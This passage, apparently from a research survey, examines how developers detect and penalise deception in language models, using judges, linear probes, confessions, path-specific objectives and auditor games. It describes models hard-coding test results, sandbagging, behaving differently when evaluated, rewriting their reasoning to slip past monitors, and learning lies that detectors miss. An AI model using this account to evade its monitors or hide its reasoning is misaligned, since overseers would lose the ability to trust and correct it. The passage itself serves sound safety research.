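Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned this or merely picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues think it was probably a habit, because the task was so narrow, but say that confirming this would take further investigation. A penalty might reasonably target both, but a detector that works on habits may fail on planned deception, and developers need clear cases of each to test this.

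Researchers often induce deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario, where it may only be playing a role. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may be sincere in context. Ren and colleagues tried to keep obvious fiction and prompts that cite new evidence out of their benchmark, but Smith and colleagues still use one of its examples to illustrate the role-play problem.

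The 2025 survey *AI Deception* does not require intent. It counts a signal as deceptive if the signal gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition would include the last row of the table, where the reviewer's belief is true but differs from the agent's. To distinguish deception from error, the survey suggests checking whether the false signal becomes more likely when the reward for it is higher, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. The company could vary the reward for acceptance and see whether the agent makes more unfounded claims of success when the reward is higher.

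### Checking what the agent writes

The most direct measurement checks whether a statement matches a reference answer, and it needs no other labels. It suits mathematics, or a bug fix for which the company has kept some tests hidden, but it can't be used where nobody knows the truth. Like the fact-based definition, it misses true but misleading statements and punishes honest mistakes.

A judge, usually another language model, takes the question and the agent's answer and returns a verdict or a score. It can work without reference answers, but developers need some human-labelled examples to measure how often its verdicts are right. A judge that receives only the report "All tests now pass" has no evidence of deception. If it also receives the code, it might detect that the outputs are hard-coded.

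Ren and colleagues built 1,500 examples, each with one prompt that pressures the model to assert something false and others that ask about the same matter neutrally. They found that a judge was unreliable when asked directly whether a model's answer matched its belief, so the judge only extracts the position that each response takes, and ordinary code compares the positions. The results agreed with manual labels in 86.4% of 150 test cases. Among ten prominent models in early 2025, the measured rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

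As a training penalty, this method would take a lot of compute, because establishing a belief requires asking each question at least three more times. The agent might lower the penalty by learning to give the false answer to the neutral question too. Developers could guard against that by taking beliefs from a fixed earlier copy of the model, although the copy's beliefs would gradually go out of date.

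### Judging the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge that reads both the reasoning and the answer can catch an answer that is true but misleading if the agent wrote down its plan to mislead, but it misses plans that the agent doesn't write down. Training or checking such a judge requires examples of reasoning that people or a trusted model have labelled as deceptive or not.

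Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, train a model to do this judging itself. After its reasoning and before its answer, the model writes a comment on whether the reasoning is deceptive or unsafe. Their reinforcement learning objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R_a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_s \ge 0 \ \text{ for every answer}$$

where *R*ₐ scores the final answer for qualities such as helpfulness. The self-monitor reward *R*ₛ is 0 if the monitor finds no deception in the reasoning and a negative number if it does. They solve this with the Lagrangian method. Because *R*ₛ is never positive, the constraint leaves no room to spare, and under the standard update the multiplier λ can rise or stay level but never fall.

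To teach the model to write these comments, Ji and colleagues collected an existing model's reasoning on a set of safety questions. GPT-4o wrote a risk assessment and an explanation for each piece of reasoning, and human annotators corrected them. Ji and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to produce the reasoning, then the comment, then a safe answer.

DeceptionBench is a set of 180 scenarios built by the same researchers who fine-tuned the models. It counts a response as deceptive when the reasoning agrees with the view the model expresses under a neutral prompt but the final answer does not. Fine-tuning on examples with comments, before any use of the self-monitor reward, lowered the rate of deception from 37.4% to 20.6% for Llama and from 27.2% to 15.6% for Qwen, an average relative reduction of 43.8%. The comments account for only part of this reduction.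 Llama deceived in 24.6% of cases and Qwen in 26.1% when fine-tuned on the same reasoning and answers without the comments, so the comments made a large difference for Qwen and a small one for Llama.

Ji and colleagues tested the self-monitor reward itself in a separate experiment, training Gemma-3-12B for 150 steps to be helpful regardless of harm. The prompts described the model as either under evaluation or deployed. With a reward for the final answer alone, deceptive reasoning became more common and the model's behaviour in the two settings diverged. Penalties from an outside model made deceptive reasoning rarer, but the behaviour still diverged. With the self-monitor reward, the model showed less deceptive reasoning and a smaller gap in behaviour.

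A model that grades itself could learn to report no problems, so Ji and colleagues took the labels from a separate copy of the monitor, which they updated only every 15 steps. This slows such gaming but does not rule it out. They acknowledge that the method assumes the model is aligned enough to diagnose itself, and that it may not work in adversarial settings.

### Linear probes

A probe takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an answer, rather than the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give one score. Training it requires examples labelled as deceptive or honest, with all the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe. In principle it could detect a deceptive plan that appears nowhere in the text, but it misses forms of deception that don't closely enough resemble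 its training examples.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, made an early attempt to turn a probe into a penalty. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Their probe used the activations of the reward model, and they subtracted the probe's output from the reward:

$$\hat{R}(t) = R(t) - \lambda\, S(t)$$

Here *t* is the prompt and answer, *R* is the original reward and *S* is the sycophancy score. The researchers generated 32 comments on each poem in a set and chose λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward. If the standard deviation for a poem were typically 2 for the rewards and 3 for the sycophancy scores, λ would be 0.5. *S* is negative for answers the probe classifies as non-sycophantic, so these earn a bonus, which might favour needlessly contrary answers.

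Papadatos and Freedman then had a model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems that the user had claimed to like or dislike, and kept the highest-scoring comment for each. Choosing from more comments made the selected ones more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the penalised one. This procedure selects among a model's answers without changing the model, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained for many steps would learn to fool the probe. Smith and colleagues also point out that developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour alone, which makes it an easier target than planned deception.

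Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested probes on deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. Accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on models above 7 billion, and over 90% on versions of those models trained to reason. These differences matter for the size of the penalty. Let *t* be the true positive rate, the share of deceptive answers that a detector flags, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. If each flag costs λ, hard-coding earns 1.0 − λ*t* on average and a real attempt earns 0.6 − λ*f*, so the real attempt wins only if

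$$\lambda\,(t - f) > 0.4$$

λ must exceed 0.5 when *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and 0.8 when *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.25. If the detector is no better than chance, *t* = *f* and no value of λ is large enough.

Boxo and colleagues also repeatedly removed the direction that a probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. A penalty on one direction might therefore leave many others that carry the same information.

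### Confessions

Developers can also ask a model in a follow-up question whether its last answer was a lie. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o this in a way meant to remove the original pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. This method requires no labels, but it misses deception that the model conceals or fails to detect.

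Penalizing these admissions would give the model a reason to hide more. Suppose the company subtracts 0.8 from the reward whenever the coding agent admits to hard-coding. An agent that hard-codes and admits it receives 0.2, while one that denies it receives 1.0, so training reinforces denial.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the answer. The coding agent would keep its 1.0 for hard-coding and earn additional reward for admitting it.

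Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding a model for confessing to an "anonymous tip line" that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in. They also explain why the model shouldn't learn to fool the confession judge as well. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, it earns more reward by cheating. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily check. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing earns more as long as the judge accepts truthful confessions more than half the time.

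OpenAI tested confession training with a deliberately weak judge. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, while the accuracy of the model's confessions to them rose, eventually approaching 100%. Confession training did not need labels showing which answers had broken the rules.

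Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because that is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model had broken its instructions half the time. Most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, so confessions are better at revealing what the model knows it did wrong than at revealing honest mistakes. Barak and colleagues found that further training made admissions clearer in most tests but apparently less so in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it wanted to avoid a high score. They also note that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about and leave out what they did not think to ask.

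Confessing a violation doesn't reduce the model's task reward. This makes confessions honest, but it also means they don't discourage deception, since hard-coding still earns more than a real attempt. If OpenAI subtracted task reward for confessed violations, the model would again have an incentive to deny them. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. The company could use them to find and fix tests that reward hard-coding.

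### Removing the incentive

A developer can also try to remove the agent's reason to deceive, which does not require detecting deception. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from "delicate state", meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's beliefs.

In a causal diagram, arrows show what influences what. The coding agent's action affects the reward along two paths, one through the software and the other through the reviewer's belief. Ordinary training uses both paths. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the action to the belief, so that only the effect on the software counts. To do this, the calculation replaces the reviewer's actual belief with the one she would have held if the agent had taken some default action, such as submitting the code without a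 report.

Suppose an agent gets 0.3 if its software works and 0.7 if the reviewer believes it works. A real attempt succeeds 60% of the time, so with an honest report it earns 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60 on average. Hard-coding with a false report earns 0.70. Now suppose the second part of the reward depends instead on the reviewer's default belief, which is that the fix works half the time. This change doesn't require classifying reports as true or false, and it makes the second part 0.35 for both options, so the real attempt earns 0.53 and hard-coding earns 0.35.

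Cutting the path matters most under the intention-based definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Without that path, an agent that is optimal for the new objective has no reason to mislead the reviewer, though it might still do so as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues show how this works with a simulated agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1. A short route gives 10, but a person is in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and gets 10. An agent trained as though the person always stayed on the path takes the long route. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short route, because it still responds to the actual state of its environment.

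Their second experiment simulates a system that recommends articles, with users' preferences as the delicate state. The path-specific objective slowed the change in preferences but did not stop it, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their preferences. The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The method also requires estimating what would have happened under the default action. Experiments generally can't provide this estimate beyond a single step without further assumptions, so developers need a good simulation or a rough substitute, such as holding the state fixed.

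In Sahbane and colleagues' war game, a path-specific objective makes a weak defender retreat honestly. In their second game, one player can earn points only by telling another which of three numbers is correct. The path-specific objective gives that player no reason to send one message over another, so it learns nothing. Shielding, an alternative, checks each candidate policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. This produced the best honest policy in both games, but it requires a safe policy to start from and tests every possible situation, which may be impractical beyond toy problems.

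The coding agent's report is like a message in the second game, because its whole purpose is to influence what the reviewer believes. A path-specific objective gives the agent no reason either to lie in the report or to make it useful. A company that wants informative reports would still have to reward their accuracy, which requires one of the measurements above.

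## What models learn when deception is penalised

An agent that loses reward when overseers detect its deception can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving only where they won't notice. Undetected deception often brings more reward than honesty, so the result of training depends on how often overseers detect deception and how large the penalty is.

### The deterrence margin

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a calculation in which an offender weighs the expected gain against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two language models, a solver that does the task and an auditor that decides whether to check the result. The theory requires only that training makes better-rewarded behaviour more probable, so the solver doesn't have to think about its chances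 of getting caught.

The solver receives a reward $r_A$ if an audit finds its work aligned or if no audit takes place, and a lower reward $r_M$ if an audit finds misbehaviour. Misbehaving also brings an extra gain Ω, whether or not anyone checks. If the auditor checks with probability *p*, aligned work always earns $r_A$, while misbehaviour earns $r_A - p\,(r_A - r_M) + \Omega$ on average. Subtracting one from the other gives the deterrence margin:

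$$I = p\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

Training pushes the solver towards alignment when the margin is positive and towards misbehaviour when it is negative.

For the coding agent, Ω is 0.4, the extra reward that hard-coding earns over a real attempt. If the gap between the rewards for aligned and caught behaviour is 2, the margin is 2*p* − 0.4, and the company has to audit more than 20% of answers to deter hard-coding. Auditing 30% gives a margin of +0.2, and auditing 10% gives −0.2. If the gap were 0.4 or less, even auditing every answer would not make hard-coding worse than a real attempt.

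This calculation assumes that audits are always right. If they instead have a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, the margin becomes *p*(*t* − *f*)($r_A$ − $r_M$) − Ω. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the company has to audit more than 25% of answers, and with *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.25, more than 40%. Agarwal and colleagues also allow for a solver that sometimes does the opposite of what it aims to do, for instance by stating a falsehood that it takes to be true. If that happens 10% of the time, the 25% threshold rises to about 31%, because punishment then depends less on the solver's aim.

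### When the auditor also learns

The formula seems to recommend enormous penalties, because with a gap of 20 the company would need to audit only 2% of answers. But in Agarwal and colleagues' model the auditor learns from rewards too. Suppose it earns 1 for catching misbehaviour, pays 0.1 for every audit, and loses a further 0.5 whenever the audited work turns out to be aligned. If a share *a* of the solver's answers is aligned, an audit earns on average

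$$(1 - a) \times 1 - a \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.9 - 1.5a$$

Auditing therefore pays only while fewer than 60% of answers are aligned. The two models are in equilibrium, with neither able to gain by changing its behaviour, when

$$a^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

where $r_{\text{catch}}$, $r_{\text{audit}}$ and $r_{\text{fp}}$ are the auditor's reward for a catch, its cost per audit and its cost for a false positive.

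| Change to the rewards | Share of aligned answers | Share of answers audited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Double the solver's gap from 2 to 4 | 60% | 10% |
| Raise the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 3 | 83% | 20% |
| Cut the auditor's cost for a false positive from 0.5 to 0.1 | 82% | 20% |

Doubling the solver's gap halves the auditing and leaves the solver exactly as aligned as before. To get more aligned answers, the company has to change the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues credit this result to game theorists, who already knew it as the "paradox of penalties". They also cite laboratory experiments with people, in which harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts.

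Training also tends not to settle at the equilibrium. When nearly all answers are aligned, auditing lowers the auditor's expected reward, so the auditor stops. Hard-coding then increases the solver's reward, so the solver starts doing it, auditing becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats, much as it does with a plain Lagrange multiplier. The company would most like an aligned solver that nobody has to audit, but the two models will drift away from that state as long as Ω is above zero.

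A company that runs a fixed detector on every answer avoids the paradox, because the detector can't learn to stop flagging. The paradox returns when checks are expensive or when the company trains the checker alongside the agent. For those cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a cheap auditor screen every answer and that a judge, such as a person, review all the flagged answers and a random share ρ of the rest. Suppose the judge is always right, ρ is 10% and the gap is 2. If the auditor flags half of the hard-coded answers and no honest ones, 55% of the hard-coded answers reach the judge and the solver's margin is +0.7. If the auditor stops flagging, only 10% reach the judge and the margin drops to −0.2. Random review alone would deter hard-coding only if ρ were above 20%, but a smaller share still lets the company find some of the auditor's misses and penalise the auditor for them.

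### A coding model and its auditor

Agarwal and colleagues tested adaptive rewards on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. One copy, the solver, received a programming problem and either wrote Python code or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, saw the problem and the code, and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. A set of trusted tests then determined whether the code was correct.

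Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 GRPO steps for the solver and 75 for the auditor. Before each round, a controller picked one of eight reward profiles, which set different rewards for declining, catching bugs, missing bugs and raising false alarms. The controller aimed to maximise a separate score that represented what the developers wanted. This score was 1 for correct code without a false alarm, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that the auditor missed.

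The researchers compared this with three baselines. Two trained the same pair of models under fixed rewards, one using values of zero or one and the other using the default of the controller's eight profiles. The third trained only the solver, for the same total number of steps.

The main measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code instead of declining. Because this includes honest mistakes, a lower rate is not direct evidence of less deception. On held-out problems, the rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with the controller, while the baselines finished between 59.8% and 62.2%. The controller's rate was 52% lower than the best baseline's in relative terms. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.8% with the controller and 84.0% with the fixed zeros and ones, a relative reduction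 of 32%.

Most of the improvement came from declining more often, and the solver became little better at programming. When the researchers forced the final solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed on 85%, about the same as the original model. It did tend to decline problems it would have got wrong. When forced to answer the held-out problems, it failed on 58% overall, but on 86% of those it would have declined. On LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it scored lower than the original model on the developers' measure of value.

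Rewarding a solver for declining can also make it decline almost every problem. The solver-only baseline gave no reward for declining, but in another solver-only run the researchers gave 0.1 for declining and 1 for correct code. That solver ended up declining 97.5% of the held-out problems and all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. Its hallucination rate on the held-out problems was 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of them. Under these rewards, declining makes sense only when the chance of success is below 10%, and the solver trained with the controller got about 42% right when forced to answer. GRPO's comparison within groups may explain the collapse. When every attempt at a problem fails, declining is the only response with an above-average reward, and this tendency can then spread to problems the solver could have solved.

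The fixed default profile failed in another way. By round 46 the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as what their theory predicts, that auditing stops being worthwhile once the solver improves. But about 60% of the solver's held-out answers were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor still had many errors to catch. The size of the penalties may have mattered more, since the auditor lost 2 for an invalid test and gained only 1 for a catch. When the auditor wrote no test, the solver earned 0.1 for wrong code, the same as for declining, so it had no reason to decline.

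It is also unclear how much the controller contributed. Over the 80 rounds it used each profile between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values differed by less than 0.02. A random choice among the eight profiles might have worked as well, but none of the three baselines tested this, and each variant had only one training run. The rewards also relied on trusted tests that identified every wrong answer, including those the auditor missed, and no such tests exist for the kinds of deception that worry developers most.

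### Training with an imperfect lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) covers training in which some lies go undetected and get a higher reward than the truth. Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt with several pieces of background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

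The researchers used 5% of the examples, with correct labels, to train a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and then used this detector to help label the rest. They assumed that cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case a more expensive reviewer examines the answer and rejects the lie. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the labels favour a lie over the truth is

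$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which gives about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one, although Cundy and Gleave state the second figure as about 5%. They simulated these choices and used no human labellers.

The researchers then trained policies on the labelled pairs in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected answer less probable. The policy never writes its own answers during DPO training. For GRPO, the researchers first trained a reward model to predict the labels. The policy then wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from the reward model's scores, which let it find answers that were not in the dataset. GPT-4o judged whether the finished policies' answers were deceptive and agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

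| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the training data | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honest to deceptive policies was abrupt. Once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70–75%, more than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original model's deception rate of 22% seems surprisingly high for a model trained to be honest. A manual check showed that many of its lies were trivial or came in response to prompts in which outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie.

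### Why the average detection rate misleads

A back-of-the-envelope calculation from the three rewards suggests that a much weaker detector should have been enough. If the detector catches a share *t* of all lies, and which ones it misses is random, a lie earns on average

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

The truth earns 1, so a lie earns less on average once *t* is above one third. This is the deterrence margin again, with a gain of 1 and a gap of 3. With the labellers' preference shares of 73% and 12% instead, the threshold is about 38%. But the GRPO policies turned deceptive at detection rates around twice as high. With the detector that caught 57% of lies, a lie picked at random would have earned 0.29 on average, far less than the truth, yet the policy lied in 93% of its answers.

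The calculation fails because a true positive rate is an average over the lies in a particular dataset. A detector that catches 57% of them may catch nearly all lies of one kind and hardly any of another. GRPO makes the best-scoring answers more common, so the policy's lies shift towards the kinds that the detector misses. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the deceptive policies' lies almost always escaped the detector used in their training. If the detection rate for the policy's own lies is 5%, a lie earns 1.85, whatever the rate was on the original data. The company in the coding example would therefore have to test its detector again on answers from the trained agent, and on answers from several points during training, because the detection rate can fall as training goes on.

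The policy also receives the detector's verdict only indirectly, through a learned reward model that has to infer from the labelled pairs which lies go undetected. The data contain about 60,000 lies, so a detector that catches 95% of them misses about 3,000, while one that catches 57% misses nearly 26,000. With only 3,000 examples, the reward model may not learn what distinguishes the undetected lies, and it then gives low scores to almost all lies. A good detector can therefore produce an honest policy even though the best possible policy under these rewards would still tell undetected lies.

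Cundy and Gleave examined this with a second type of reward model that learned directly from the three reward values. It identified about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 70%, and about 35% when the rate was 88%. Over the same range, the policy's share of deceptive answers fell from about 90% to 25%. They doubt that the modest change in the reward model fully explains the large change in the policy.

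With this stronger reward model, the policy also became honest only when the detector was better. An appendix gives the threshold as about 75% for the stronger model and 60% for the ordinary one, although the main text gives 70–75% for the ordinary one. Whichever figure is right, a more capable reward model seems to make the same detector less effective. This matters for larger systems because Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples. But detection is also somewhat easier with larger models. A standard measure of detector quality, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.981 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. The policies trained in the experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, and the results showed no clear trend with size.

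### What kept the policies honest

Lowering the detector's threshold is the simplest way to catch more lies. Allowing it to flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies it caught from about 68% to 91%, which was enough to move GRPO policies from the range where deception is likely to one where honesty is likely. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. In the standard version of the method, a reviewer checks each flagged answer, so false positives don't affect the labels, but each one adds to the cost of review.

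A developer could save that cost by rejecting every flagged answer without a review. With a detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers, this would avoid 48,600 expensive reviews in a dataset of this size. In preliminary tests, the results resembled those of the standard method until the detector's true positive rate passed 90%. Above that rate, deception increased again, and the detector also flagged many truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these mistakes gave the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector.

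The KL penalty also made a large difference. Its reference policy was an early version of the model that rarely lied. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, policies trained with a KL coefficient below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers around 90% of the time, while larger coefficients reduced deception towards zero. When the detector caught about 91%, the coefficient mattered much less. With DPO, the coefficient made no significant difference, and deception stayed below 10% even when it was very small.

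Developers usually add the KL penalty to keep a model's language from degenerating, so those who reduce it to speed up learning may be removing a safeguard against deception without knowing it. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.04 was already below the 0.05 mark, and Agarwal and colleagues used no KL penalty at all, though differences in reward scale make these comparisons rough. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using smaller and smaller coefficients, and they question whether a strong penalty is practical for the largest systems. If the reference policy were itself deceptive, the penalty would also discourage the model from becoming honest.

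DPO's better record comes with a drawback. The policy learns only from answers already in the dataset, so it has little opportunity to find either lies that the detector misses or better ways of doing its job. Policies that learn from their own answers generally perform better on ordinary tasks. The coding agent has to try out fixes to learn which ones work, so giving up exploration would remove much of the reason for using reinforcement learning.

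Developers can still sometimes recognise a deceptive policy after training. Most answers from the GRPO policy trained with the 57% detector scored just below that detector's threshold, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers normally do. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false positives. This works less well for the DPO policy, because 85% of its answers were truthful and many of those also had raised scores.

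The experiment used a single dataset in which every question has one truthful and one deceptive answer. It didn't measure how useful the answers were, so it can't show how a deception penalty competes with a task reward such as passing tests. In a deployed system, lies would also be rarer and less like the examples the detector was trained on. Cundy and Gleave expect detection accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty to matter in other settings too, but they don't expect the exact thresholds to carry over. They advise using detectors that catch more than 90% of relevant lies, limiting exploration, staying close to a trusted and honest reference policy, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

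### "Don't get caught"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025) that these failures follow from a general problem with behaviourist rewards, which depend only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying in practice penalises only the lies that someone detects. Training on it is equally compatible with the agent learning "don't lie" or "don't get caught". Whenever the agent tells a successful lie and gets more reward for it, training favours the second lesson. Byrnes expects a capable agent that has learned this lesson to behave well when observed and look for chances to misbehave unobserved, including in ways far more serious than anything it did in training.

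One reply is that language models start learning their values before reinforcement learning, first from an enormous amount of human text and then from examples of good answers. They may therefore already tend towards honesty, so that later training only has to preserve it. Byrnes accepts a version of this limit, applying his argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Policies that the KL penalty kept close to an honest starting point remained honest even with a mediocre detector, which supports the reply. But the starting point offers less protection as developers do more reinforcement learning and loosen that penalty.

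Another reply is that an agent that gets caught nearly every time will learn not to lie, because that is the simpler rule and it gets away with lying too rarely to learn anything else. GRPO policies trained with detection rates above 90% were mostly honest. But Byrnes's argument concerns agents capable enough to find the remaining exceptions, and results from a model with 8 billion parameters can't settle that. The experiment with the stronger reward model gives him some support, since the policy became deceptive at a detection rate that had previously been high enough to prevent this.

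Byrnes exempts rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking. Cundy and Gleave's detector read activations but did not provide such a reward, because they ran it on the original model's activations as that model processed the answer. The same prompt and answer therefore always got the same score, regardless of which policy wrote the answer or why, so in Byrnes's terms the detector still judged visible behaviour. A probe on the trained policy's own activations would come closer to reading its thoughts, but training could then change those activations as well as the answers, and the probe might stop working.

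How developers describe a behaviour during training can also affect what the model learns from it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive and sabotage in unrelated situations. When the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A deception penalty may have the opposite effect, because it marks cheating as forbidden while training still rewards cheating that goes undetected.

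### Keeping reasoning away from graders

A model's chain of thought can reveal plans to deceive. Developers who penalise those plans directly can lose the most informative evidence of deception without removing the deception. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a monitor to penalise reasoning about how to cheat on a task. Cundy and Gleave recount that the model's written reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

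OpenAI published its current guidelines for reinforcement learning in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders, the models that score answers during training, should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Under these guidelines, the coding agent would lose reward for hard-coding in its code, but not for reasoning about hard-coding.

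The company has not always followed this policy. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent models, and warns that a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write misleading reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. OpenAI has kept the policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company tests during training and before deployment how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

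OpenAI tries to avoid grading reasoning, which rules out some proposed penalties, such as Ji and colleagues' penalty on deceptive reasoning. Keeping reasoning out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure on it, though. If a company trains several versions of its coding agent and releases the one whose reasoning triggers the fewest alarms, it is still selecting for reasoning that looks innocent. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from thousands of training updates, because choosing among a few versions conveys far less information about the monitor, but it grows each time the company discards a version and tries again.

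## Penalties on unwarranted confidence

A confidence penalty compares an agent's stated confidence with how often it is right, so it also covers claims about which the agent has no settled belief. Developers don't have to label the agent's beliefs or intentions, but they do need a way to check its answers.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If an agent's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why language models still state plausible falsehoods after training. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the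 ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so training a model to score well on them also trains it to guess.

Group comparison in GRPO has the same effect. "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so it scores below the group average whenever another answer happens to be right, and training makes it rarer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a two-valued reward quickly drove abstention (admitting not knowing) to almost zero.

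### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more answers. The best possible score is zero, but a low ECE doesn't make the confidence informative. A model that is right on 60% of questions can reach zero by stating 60% confidence every time.

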